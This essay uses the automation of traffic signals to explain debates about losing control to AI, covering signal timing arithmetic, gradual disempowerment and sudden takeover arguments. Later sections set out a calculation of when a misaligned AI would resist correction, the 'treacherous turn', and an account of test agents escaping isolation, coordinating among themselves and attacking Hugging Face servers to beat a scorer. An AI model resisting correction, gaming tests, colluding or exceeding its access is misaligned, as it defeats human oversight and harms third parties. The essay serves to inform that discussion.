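# Automated Traffic Signals and Human Control: Near-Term and Long-Term Concerns About AI

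## What a traffic signal decides and what people decide

A traffic signal uses coloured lights to give some road users the right of way over others at a junction. A signal controller in a roadside cabinet switches the lights according to a program, and for most of the day nobody watches it. Police officers once did this work by hand. Some cities now let AI systems set the timing too, and at least one researcher on AI risk has listed traffic lights among the things people have already surrendered control over.

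When a machine decides who stops and who goes, what a person gives up depends largely on what "decides" covers. An officer directing traffic at a junction chose whom to wave through, for how long, and what counted as a fair wait for everyone else. Over about a century, signals separated these choices, and machines took over only some of them.

### From police officers to computers

In 1722, three men directed traffic on London Bridge. The first traffic signal was installed outside the Houses of Parliament in December 1868. A constable still directed the traffic, turning a crank that raised and lowered the signal's semaphore arms and swung the red and green glass of its gas lantern. The signal made his decisions visible from farther away. Within a month, it exploded after a gas leak and injured him.

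A person also decided when early electric signals changed. In 1917 Salt Lake City connected six junctions to one manual switch, so a single operator changed all of them at once, probably without being able to see most of them. Automatic timers later took over this task. Los Angeles had automated signals at five places on Broadway in 1920, and Houston's signal towers got timers in 1922. Cities adopted timers partly to save money. New York reassigned all but 500 of the 6,000 officers on its traffic squad and saved $12.5 million. Many urban groups also preferred timers because they did not share officers' prejudices. But a timer could not detect traffic as an officer could, so it would hold a green light for an empty street.

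Detectors let signals respond to traffic. Baltimore put the first traffic-actuated signal into use on 21 February 1928, according to a summary in the Texas Transportation Institute's *Computer Traffic Control* (1963). Drivers triggered it by sounding their horns until a vehicle detector made that unnecessary. In 1952 a single computer in Denver took control of 120 lights, using six pressure-sensitive detectors to measure traffic. Toronto adopted computer control in the 1960s and in September 1990 began running SCOOT (Split Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique) at 75 junctions, according to Traffic Technology's *SCOOT in Toronto* (1995). The software adjusts the signals' splits, cycles and offsets. *Traffic signals*, a short history in Washington State Magazine, ends with control moving toward AI.

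### What a timing plan contains

Four terms describe nearly everything a signal does. The definitions here follow the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), the standard American handbook. A phase is a unit of time that controls one or more movements, such as northbound and southbound traffic going straight ahead. The cycle is one complete sequence of phases. A split is the share of the cycle that a phase gets, including the yellow and the short all-red period after it. The offset is the time relationship between a junction's main green and a master clock, and it matters only where junctions work together. If two junctions are 300 metres apart, vehicles moving at 50 kilometres an hour take about 22 seconds to travel between them, so setting the second junction's offset 22 seconds later than the first's lets them arrive on green.

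Under fixed-time control, all of these values follow a set plan. Most fixed-time signals have several plans, with a different cycle, splits and offsets for different hours, according to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). Fixed timing suits city centres, where traffic is regular and junctions are close together. It needs no detectors, so detector failures cannot affect it, but it cannot respond to an unplanned surge in traffic.

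In actuated control, people choose the time settings, and the controller determines when to end each green within those limits, based on the vehicles it detects. For example, when a car reaches the detector on a side street, the controller registers a call and, after the main road's turn ends, gives the side street a minimum green of, say, 6 seconds. Each further car restarts a timer of perhaps 3 seconds. Once the minimum has passed and the timer has run out, the green ends, which engineers call a gap-out. If cars keep coming while someone waits on the main road, the green ends at a maximum of, say, 30 seconds. The maximum also guards against a broken detector that reports a car continuously.

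Those numbers depend partly on people's judgment, such as whether greater safety is worth a little extra delay. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, the predecessor of the National Academies handbook, reports that some practitioners defend a minimum green of 15 seconds or more at certain junctions, while others use as little as 2. It also cites simulations by a researcher named Lin, in which delay was lowest with a minimum green under 4 seconds. The typical values FHWA lists for large urban roads are longer, from 7 to 15 seconds, because drivers expect a green to last and a very short one risks rear-end crashes.

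Adaptive control continually recalculates signal timing from traffic data. The National Academies define it mainly by its lack of plans tied to the time of day. Software chooses the cycle, splits and offsets that an engineer would otherwise have set in advance, but it still works within limits. For example, installations of SCATS, an adaptive system developed in Sydney, typically have a maximum cycle time.

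### The part that software cannot overrule

A separate piece of hardware in the signal cabinet, the conflict monitor, checks the controller's outputs against a list of permitted combinations, whether the timing program is old or new. If two crossing streams of traffic, such as northbound and eastbound, both get a green, the monitor overrides the controller and sets the junction flashing red in every direction. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the regional planning council for Kansas City, describes the monitor as protection against a malfunctioning controller.

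If an AI system running a junction commanded conflicting greens, the monitor would still block them, whatever the reason for the command. But a plan that leaves a side street waiting for several minutes would pass the conflict check, because it gives no conflicting greens. People also wrote the list of permitted combinations, and the monitor would allow any unsafe combination they had included by mistake.

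### A worked example

The choice of cycle length shows how arithmetic and judgement mix. A short cycle wastes time, because every change of phase has a few seconds in which nobody can use the junction. A long cycle keeps people waiting for their turn. The most widely used answer is a formula named after the British researcher F. V. Webster, which gives the cycle with the least delay:

C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

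C is the cycle length in seconds. L is the total lost time across all phases in a cycle. Y is the sum of the flow ratios for each phase. A phase's flow ratio is the traffic on its busiest approach or lane divided by the most traffic that could pass if the light stayed green.

At an example junction with two phases, the main road carries 720 vehicles an hour in its busiest lane and the side road carries 540. Either lane could pass 1,800 an hour if its light stayed green. The flow ratios are therefore 0.40 and 0.30, and their sum, Y, is 0.70. Each change of phase loses 4 seconds, so the lost time per cycle, L, is 8 seconds.

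It helps to find first the shortest cycle that could work at all. The green time in each cycle is C − 8, and the traffic needs 0.70 of C, so C must be at least 8 / 0.30, or about 27 seconds. At that length every second of green would have to carry a vehicle. Real vehicles arrive in irregular bunches, and the queues would grow. Webster's formula leaves room for this:

C = (1.5 × 8 + 5) / (1 − 0.70) = 17 / 0.30 ≈ 57 seconds

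Subtracting the 8 lost seconds leaves about 49 seconds of green. Dividing this in the ratio of 0.40 to 0.30 gives the main road about 28 seconds and the side road about 21, so each road uses about 82 per cent of its capacity. In practice an engineer would round the cycle up to a multiple of 5, as the University of Idaho's *Cycle Length Determination* recommends. Here that makes the cycle 60 seconds, with greens of about 30 and 22 seconds.

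A controller can do this calculation instantly, and a person can do it with a pencil, but the inputs depend on human choices. Although traffic counts are measurements, an engineer chose which hour to count and which hour to design for. The lost time depends on how long the agency thinks the yellow and all-red periods must be for safety, and on how many phases it wants. Suppose the agency adds a separate phase for turning traffic to prevent collisions, with a flow ratio of 0.05 and another 4 seconds of lost time. L becomes 12, Y becomes 0.75, and the best cycle rises to 92 seconds, so everybody waits longer to make turning safer.

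Webster's formula does not include pedestrians. Suppose people crossing alongside the side-road traffic need 28 seconds, counting the walk signal and the time to clear a wide road. The side road's phase lasts only 25 seconds, 21 of green and 4 of changeover, so the engineer has to extend the green to 24 seconds. Keeping the same balance between the roads then means 32 seconds of green for the main road and a 64-second cycle. This plan is worse by Webster's measure, which is delay to vehicles, but somebody had to decide that this was the thing to minimise.

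The formula also gives cycles that are too long when Y is high. With Y at 0.90 and the original lost time, the cycle is 170 seconds, well beyond the 120 that Britain allows, and it grows without limit as Y approaches 1. *Optimal Cycle-Length Formulas for Intersections With or Without Transit Signal Priority* offers a replacement for junctions that are close to saturation or that extend the green for buses. Either the person timing the signal or whoever wrote the software must also choose which formula to use.

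### Five levels of authority

Decision authority is the recognised power to decide what is done, including the power to set goals, overrule a system and withdraw it. For a traffic signal, it can be divided into five levels. This division is a working scheme for comparing cases and does not come from traffic engineering.

| Level | An example | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the lights | Ending a green because no car has come for 3 seconds | The controller |
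| Setting the timing plan | A 60-second cycle for the morning peak | Engineers; under adaptive control, software within limits |
| Choosing the goal | Less delay for drivers, or shorter waits for people on foot | The road agency and the officials above it |
| Overriding | Putting a junction on flashing red after a crash | Operators, technicians and police |
| Replacing or removing the system | Returning to fixed timing, or taking the signal out | The road agency and the officials above it |

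Timers took over the switching of traffic lights a hundred years ago, and few people want to go back to doing it by hand. The newer systems affect the timing plan, but engineers still adjust the plan after writing it. FHWA describes agency staff watching a junction and then changing a split, an offset or a pedestrian interval to fix a local problem, and calls such observation "often critical".

Agencies time signals for different goals. American agencies have traditionally timed them to reduce delay to vehicles, often at the expense of people walking and cycling. Some agencies deliberately break up a run of green lights to discourage commuters from using a street, often at its residents' request. Several European countries time their lights so that only drivers below the speed limit get a series of green lights. The same controller can serve any of these goals. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing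 & Operations Strategies* directs agencies to guidance that starts from objectives and covers pedestrians, cyclists and public transport as well as cars.

An override is a human action that replaces the machine's decision while the system is running. According to MARC, operators in some traffic management centres can order a different plan after an accident or during roadworks. Signal cabinets typically contain a panel that police can use to turn the signal off, and Florida's transport department, FDOT, allows a manual switch to put a signal into flashing mode at any time. Overriding is one part of human oversight, which is the set of arrangements that let people monitor an automated system and correct or stop it. People can also remove a signal. Ashville, Ohio, ran one from 1932 to 1982 and then moved it to a museum.

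Automatic switching can be seen as delegation, meaning that people have given a decision to a machine and kept the power to take it back. The psychologist Joshua Greene described the underlying idea in an interview with Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He suggested that people do not mind machines making decisions as long as people have chosen which decisions the machines make. His example was a walking robot whose operator does not choose where each foot lands. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) reports that Greene's worry began with machines that act so flexibly that it becomes hard to delegate anything to them without delegating everything.

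In the same article, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Conn that "in many ways we have already surrendered control to machines", citing traffic light coordination, power plants and stock trading. He did not object to all of it. He said people accept such decisions when they are good, but would want to intervene when the machine's choice differs from their own. His traffic example mainly concerns switching lights and setting plans. Whether it also applies to the other three levels depends on who still controls them, in practice as well as formally.

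### Losing control slowly or suddenly

In discussions of AI, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter to them. Writers disagree about how it might happen.

Gradual loss of control happens when people hand over many small decisions and increasingly depend on the systems that make them. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors described a version of this in 2025 and called it "gradual disempowerment". The essay *Human empowerment in an AI society* summarises it as the economy, the state and culture relying less and less on human participation and drifting away from human interests.

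Sudden loss of control happens through the actions of one or more highly capable AI systems over a short period. The usual explanation is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend.

Either kind would be most serious if it were irreversible, meaning people could no longer undo the transfer without unacceptable losses. "Near-term" and "long-term" refer to when a risk might arrive, but people often use them to mean small and large, or certain and speculative. A gradual process could well be under way already and do its worst damage decades from now.

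There are four competing views on delegating decisions to machines. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* argues that people will hand over decisions bit by bit, for convenience or profit, until they cannot get them back. Others think the greater danger is a sudden loss of control to systems that may "actively seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", in the words of a discussion paper from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit quoted by the news site Rappler. A third group would put discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs first, because these are already harming people. Others regard all this as ordinary automation. Lia DiBello, for example, told Pew Research Center (2023) that technology has always freed people for higher-order decisions by taking over the mundane ones.

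## The view that routine delegation adds up to a loss of control

People constantly delegate decisions to accountants, thermostats, and traffic signals, and they usually stay in charge. Anyone who expects AI to be different, as the Center for Humane Technology does, has to explain why delegating some decisions would lead to delegating more, and why people could not take those decisions back.

### The argument in five steps

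No single author sets out the argument in quite this form, but its parts fit together as follows:

1. **Each delegation improves local results.** The machine does the task more cheaply, quickly or accurately, so handing the task over makes sense.
2. **People lose practice, and institutions reorganise around the machine.** They stop training staff for the old job and rewrite budgets and procedures to suit the new system.
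3. **Competition penalises those who keep people in the decision.** Slower and more expensive organisations lose customers, money or wars.
4. **People's influence falls as institutions need them less.** Employers and governments have less reason to listen to people whose work and cooperation they can do without.
5. **Reversal becomes too costly.** So much depends on the systems that switching them off would do more immediate harm than leaving them on.

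Local benefits, lost practice and competition explain why people would keep delegating, but they do not make anyone powerless. A company that hires a contractor to run its payroll soon forgets how to do it, but it still decides whom to pay. The argument depends on people losing influence, and on that loss being so difficult to reverse that it becomes permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. It adds that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment, and that people could keep their formal authority after losing their real influence.

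The closest published match to the five steps is "Erosion of Control", a short passage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security. In this forecast, AI systems first handle emails and administrative tasks, then supervise departments, and eventually run supply chains too large for any person to manage. Managers trying to keep watch find that business moves faster than they can follow. People lose the skills they would need to take charge again, and switching the systems off becomes as impractical as switching off the power grid. Governments cannot remove AI from their armed forces either, because a rival would then outmatch them. People lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". The passage gives almost no evidence for how likely any of this is.

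AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, sets out a different argument in which AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people give them most decisions where competence matters. The systems can also manipulate situations to take decisions that nobody gave them. People then lose control of the future, and it turns out badly by human standards. The same might happen if the systems were cheaper or faster but did not think better. Two of these claims go beyond delegation. Taking unassigned decisions requires AI that acts against people's wishes, and a future outside human control would be bad only if the systems in control had the wrong goals or disregarded what people wanted.

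### Where the main versions differ

One of the best-known versions of this view is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Trial and error can find the best way to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because the vote is easy to observe, but it cannot help the voter work out whether the candidate would help create the society he wants. Machine learning, in which software improves by trial and error, makes measurable goals much easier to achieve. Police forces, for example, could drive down reported crime while hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Later the fixes would become too complicated for people and would have to be automated too, with the same weakness. There might never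 be a point when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer.

In the second half of the essay, AI systems start to seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well in order to be used more widely. Testing for good behaviour might then reward systems that only look well behaved. Christiano did not know how often this would happen but thought it very plausible by default. These systems would stay useful until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then trigger that failure. People might also lose control without a visible disaster, if military leaders gave an order one day and nothing happened. Both halves assume that developers have failed to make AI systems try to do what people want.

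*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) does not need that assumption. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, boycott and strike, but more because these systems need people in order to work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI replaced that work, workers would lose much of their income, and companies would have less reason to make things for them.

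States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and to put up with some of their demands. Governments that live on oil revenue can more easily ignore the public. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers could be in a similar position, and automated security forces would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture also depends on people. An ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

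Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that could occur even if every system involved always followed its instructions. In relative disempowerment, people might be rich and comfortable but have little say in where society goes. In absolute disempowerment, they might not be able to afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses could use the same resources more profitably.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) compares two ways AI could cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by an AI far more capable than people. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. In her example, set in 2040, fake videos have ruined public debate, hacked household devices are attacking power grids, surveillance is everywhere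 and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission looks minor.

This scenario is mostly an accumulation of damage. A disinformation campaign adds to that damage even if nobody has handed a decision to a machine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) nevertheless treats accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment as a single pathway, with many AI systems involved and no single defining event. Combining them hides a practical difference. Spare capacity and backup systems could protect a society against the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but they would do little for people who had lost their influence in a society that was running smoothly.

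| Version | What builds up | How people lose control | Does it need misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Pursuit of easily measured goals, then influence-seeking AI | Slow drift, possibly followed by many systems failing at once | Yes |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Replacement of human work and thought | Institutions stop needing people and stop responding to them | No |
| Kasirzadeh | Smaller harms that weaken society | A shock causes a collapse | Not necessarily |
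| Hendrycks and colleagues | Dependence on AI under competitive pressure | People cannot afford to switch it off | No |
| AI Impacts | Decisions made by more competent systems | AI makes most decisions, including some that nobody gave it | For the decisions it takes without permission |

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to fill in the links between these stages. Sahoo imagines governments allocating resources with AI that has human-level ability in most fields. The systems respond to whatever is attracting most attention, and human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive. Governments therefore delegate more, people lose the capacity to judge the decisions, they become unable to contest them, and the arrangement becomes irreversible. Sahoo presents each stage as producing the next, but the whole sequence is less likely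 than any single step in it. If each of the four steps had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous one had, the whole sequence would have a 41 per cent chance.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how people actually use large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. It looks for what it calls situational disempowerment, in which a user ends up with a distorted picture of reality, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their values. Deferring to a machine does not count by itself. A driver who stops at a red light defers to a signal controller without any of these effects. The study treats the disempowerment Kulveit describes as more permanent and structural, but suggests how the situational kind might contribute to it. If teams of people and AI made choices that people alone would reject, and still outcompeted purely human teams, important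 work could drift away from human values.

### The five steps at a junction

Traffic signals fit the claim about local benefits well, since timers saved New York money and freed police officers for other work. Signals also show a mild form of Christiano's measurement problem. Detectors count vehicles, so software can reduce vehicle delay by trial and error, but it is much harder to count the people who gave up trying to cross the road. A signal system could improve its measured performance while making the street worse for pedestrians. But the road agency still chooses the goal and can change it.

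The arguments about lost practice and reorganisation partly apply to traffic signals. A police force that rarely posts officers at junctions has little reason to train many of them for it. But signal timing became a new skill, which engineers still practise. Adaptive control might weaken that skill too, by leaving engineers less to work out. Kulveit and colleagues expect some skills to be lost early, as employers and workers stop investing in those they think AI will soon replace. A road agency that stopped hiring timing engineers for this reason would lose expertise before it had any AI to rely on.

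Competition puts very little pressure on cities to hand their traffic signals over to AI. A city that keeps its old fixed-time signals may have slower traffic and higher costs, but it will not lose control of its junctions to a rival city. Its traffic agency faces pressure from budgets, complaints and salespeople, but it can resist all three for decades. A delivery company that insists on human dispatchers has less freedom, because its customers can switch to a cheaper company.

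The claim about falling influence is almost entirely wrong for traffic signals. An officer at a junction could hold back traffic for somebody in distress or wave a friend through. Kulveit and colleagues see such discretion as one of the ties between a state and its people, since human officials can bend a rule or refuse an order. Signals removed a little of that discretion, and they also removed the officers' prejudices. Everyone else kept their jobs, and people could still vote and complain to the road agency.

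The cost of reversing the change depends on what people want to go back to. Returning from adaptive to fixed-time control mostly means preparing timing plans and keeping them up to date. Returning to police officers would be far more expensive. Staffing one junction around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four officers working 40 hours each, so a city with 1,000 signals would need about 4,200 officers. A city could still afford to staff its most important junctions this way for a day or two.

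### Automation that leaves people necessary

The danger that Kulveit and his co-authors describe depends on human work and thought becoming unnecessary across society, so the number of automated devices in a country is a poor measure of it. A country could put a computer at every junction and still need taxpayers, soldiers, nurses and civil servants as much as before.

Kulveit and colleagues draw this distinction themselves. Earlier machines made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. New York's reassigned traffic officers fit this pattern. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to choose the sum as well as do it, and eventually to do nearly all other mental work better than people can. Workers could then no longer move on to more complex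 jobs.

Traffic signals therefore give little support to the theory of gradual disempowerment, even though Yampolskiy cites them as an example of control that people have already surrendered. They fit better with the main counterargument that AI Impacts lists to its own case, which is that owning software far superior to themselves does not generally disempower people, even when it makes many decisions while carrying out their wishes.

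A good record with narrow machines does not prove that general ones will be safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI takes over more and more tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If the economy behaved like this, a long period of useful automation and rising pay would come before the collapse. People would see the same thing if the theory were wrong, so such a period would not show whether it is right.

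The share of national income that goes to workers would be a better test of the theory, and the paper proposes tracking it alongside the share that goes to AI. In the United States, the workers' share stayed at around 60 per cent throughout the century in which traffic signals went from hand cranks to computers. A lasting fall, with income moving to AI systems and their owners, would be stronger evidence for the theory than the spread of automated junctions.

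Signals could still become part of a more serious transfer of control. Suppose a city used AI to time its lights, choose which roads to build, answer residents' complaints and write the reports that councillors read. The councillors would keep their formal power to set goals, but they would have few independent ways to check whether the system was meeting them. The danger would come from combining these uses, and the city could automate its signals without the others.

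### Objections and replies

The economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but said he was "very far from convinced". In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asked when humans had ever been in control. He expects many people to own AI, since developers were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek for very little money. He also points out that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, with or without AI, but that most individuals are safe because the powerful rarely unite. He sees no reason why AI systems would unite either, especially Chinese systems with American ones, so he expects checks and balances to last.

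The demand for a theory of collusion only partly applies to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe companies and governments responding separately to similar incentives, much as many firms might close their typing pools without discussing it. They claim only that people now have enough influence to keep institutions roughly on their side, not that people have full control. Cowen's point that rivalry among the powerful protects ordinary people is harder to answer. On Kulveit's theory, the rivals compete for people largely because people are useful to them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Pensioners are a partial test. Most do little paid work and still have considerable political power, which favours Cowen. But their governments still depend on the work of younger people, so their case does not show what would happen if hardly anyone's work mattered.

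Other critics argue that people would keep their power as long as AI systems were aligned with the wishes of their owners and users. Shareholders would still own the companies that ran the AI and could use AI advisers to invest as well as anyone. Voters could tax the profits and share them out. Political leaders could ask a truthful AI where current trends were heading and change course in time. On this view, people lose out only if the AI is misaligned or if a few people seize its benefits, and both are more familiar dangers.

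Supporters of this view reply that ownership and voting rights need someone to enforce them. A worker whose savings disappear can still earn a wage, but someone living entirely on dividends or state payments depends on the government to honour its promises. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the government would have less reason to do so once it no longer needed that person's work or taxes. Ownership did not protect England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. Aligning an AI also doesn't settle whose wishes it follows. A tax agency's AI might serve the agency faithfully without helping the public influence the agency.

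Kulveit calls a common pattern in these debates a "shell game". If someone points out that workers may lose their economic power, the answer is that the state will redistribute wealth. If someone asks why the state would keep doing that, the answer is that people in a democratic culture will insist on it. If someone asks what will protect that culture from AI-made propaganda, the answer is state regulation. Each answer is reasonable alone, but each relies more on an institution that faces the same pressure as the one it is supposed to rescue.

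This is a good reply to anyone who studies one institution at a time, but it does not show that all three will fail. Economies, states and cultures could also support one another. For example, voters could defend their incomes, which in turn give them political leverage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems are neutral with respect to human values, and cite the tobacco industry, which used its money to influence both laws and attitudes. But neutral connections can also carry good influence. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on the incentive to replace people, and it is only as strong as the evidence that AI will be able to replace them nearly everywhere.

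Critics also dispute the theory's premise that institutions begin "fairly aligned" with what people want, arguing that many already serve a wealthy minority. If they are right, ordinary people have less influence to lose, but they may also be in more danger, because the theory relies on working institutions to notice the problem and respond. Kulveit and colleagues answer in a footnote that they do not claim institutions are just or satisfy everybody, only that some alignment exists and AI threatens it. This answer preserves the theory's logic, since even weak protection is worth keeping, but it does not help anyone measure how much protection there is, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that they lack an outside standard for doing so. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses gradual disempowerment in armed forces and finds that researchers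 still need a formal framework that clearly defines it. Without one, people might not detect the loss of control until they had already given up their authority.

The most detailed recent criticism is *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) by Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. He accuses both Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh of treating technology as a force that pushes society in one direction. In their accounts, he argues, feedback loops only make the risk worse, and societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the process might branch, stop or reverse. He also thinks fear of advanced AI could cause a major social upheaval before the technology itself does, and calls this a "social singularity".

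The criticism is partly unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses protest, regulation and taxes on AI, and concludes that people can still intervene. But resistance in its scenarios usually fails or backfires, and Jedlička is right to ask why. Resistance worked in one small case, when residents persuaded agencies to time traffic signals to slow commuters. The residents risked little, because slower commuting did not threaten their town's survival. A country that limited AI in its factories or its army might lose much more, and Christiano expected such countries to fall behind quickly. Opposition on that scale would probably succeed only if several rival countries accepted the same limits.

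## The view that the greater danger is a sudden loss of control

Gradual loss of control could happen even if every AI system follows its instructions. Other writers worry most about a system that does not follow them and is capable enough to stop people from correcting it. They think a single laboratory could cause a disaster with such a system, even if it controlled nothing when first switched on. In their view, automating every junction in a city would not bring disaster much closer.

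The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses that word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, predict that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues are more cautious in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They argue that people may irreversibly lose control of advanced AI and that society is not preparing for that possibility.

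### From a wrong goal to resistance

The argument starts with how AI systems are trained. Developers reward a modern system for some results and not others, rather than programming its goal line by line, and it ends up with whatever habits earned the reward. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons why those habits may not be what the developers wanted. The reward usually leaves out part of what they intended, so a system can earn it without doing everything they had in mind. Training also cannot cover every situation the system will meet later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet foods were rich in energy, though people later invented sweeteners that contain almost none.

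A "goal" here means an outcome that the system's actions tend to bring about. A system can have one without having feelings or hating people. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It would make more of them if it stayed switched on, kept its goal unchanged and obtained more materials. Much the same steps would help a system achieve almost any other goal, so anyone who might switch it off or retrain it would be an obstacle.

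Whether an AI system with the wrong goal does better by resisting correction depends on how likely resistance is to work. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that people will notice the goal is wrong and change it, and that the system will otherwise achieve that goal. Cooperating then gives it a 70 per cent chance of success. If it resists and fails, people shut it down and it achieves nothing, so resisting is better only if it would work more than 70 per cent of the time. A weak system with a 20 per cent chance of resisting successfully does better by cooperating, while a very capable one with a 95 per cent chance does better by resisting. In general, if people will correct the system with probability *c*, resisting is the better choice when its chance of working is above 1 − *c*.

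The same system might therefore behave well for years and then stop once its abilities or access had grown, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". Closer supervision alone does not remove the problem. If *c* rises to 90 per cent, resistance is worthwhile at anything above 10 per cent, so people also have to make resistance harder.

All of this requires a system that can plan. Such a system has to compare possible futures, including ones in which people step in, and choose actions whose benefits come much later. It also needs general ability, because a system that excelled at hiding a copy of itself could still fail at misleading an auditor or earning money. Finally, it needs resources, such as computing power, network access, money or people's trust. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future systems might gather all of these, influence important decision-makers and copy themselves onto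 servers around the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would be left to learn from the first failure with a system able to overpower humanity. Lessons from weaker systems might not carry over, since those systems never had a good chance of overpowering humanity.

The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that a system has an imperfect goal to the claim that it would resist people to pursue that goal. A system that has learned to finish a short task by a shortcut has the wrong goal, but that goal gives it little reason to keep itself running after the task is done. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training on long, difficult tasks to give systems such a reason, because it rewards getting around obstacles, and people trying to stop a system are obstacles too. Evidence about what training produces in real systems can support or weaken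 this claim.

### Why a traffic signal is not a small version of this

A signal controller can have the first part of the problem, for example when its software reduces vehicle delay in a way that leaves pedestrians worse off. But it can only hold a green, end it, or adjust a cycle, split or offset. It plans seconds or minutes ahead, for the queues at its own junction and perhaps the next few.

The controller's timing calculation does not represent the engineer who might replace the program. When a technician sets the junction to flashing red, the controller can no longer choose the signals. It has no action that would prevent this, so it never compares cooperating with resisting. A faster processor or better traffic data would improve the timing without adding planning, general ability or resources, and installing ten thousand such controllers would not add planning either.

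This is why people who fear a sudden loss of control can be relaxed about traffic lights. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to spare small, predictable AI models from undue bureaucracy and to concentrate on the few most powerful systems. But if a city put a general-purpose AI in charge of its traffic centre, with access to email, purchasing and the controllers' software, the danger would come from that AI, and the traffic lights would be among the things it could affect.

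Holders of this view accept one link between ordinary automation and the larger danger, which is that connected infrastructure gives a capable system more to act on. Bengio and colleagues imagine AI exploiting flaws in the computers behind communications, banking, supply chains, armed forces and governments. Software elsewhere cannot reach a timer in an unconnected cabinet, but it may be able to reach a networked junction. In the calculation above, each useful connection raises the chance that resistance would work. Traffic signals would add little to that chance compared with banks or power stations, and the conflict monitor would still block conflicting greens. Human attackers can already use the same connections today.

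The two fears also overlap because gradual delegation could give a system with the wrong goals the resources it would otherwise have to seize. Bengio and colleagues note that AI would not need to scheme for influence if companies, governments and armies gave it that influence to keep up with their rivals.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI systems at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It was running ExploitGym, which tests whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a particular piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and relied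 on isolating them from one another and from the internet.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from that group. If an agent cannot solve a task honestly, any cheating method that might work improves its chance of success.

The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They reached the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform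 where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code and data. About 95 per cent of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

OpenAI's report stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to steal, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the automatic scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the proof for any task, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject a proof obtained improperly. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding material that would show them how to get round the check they expected.

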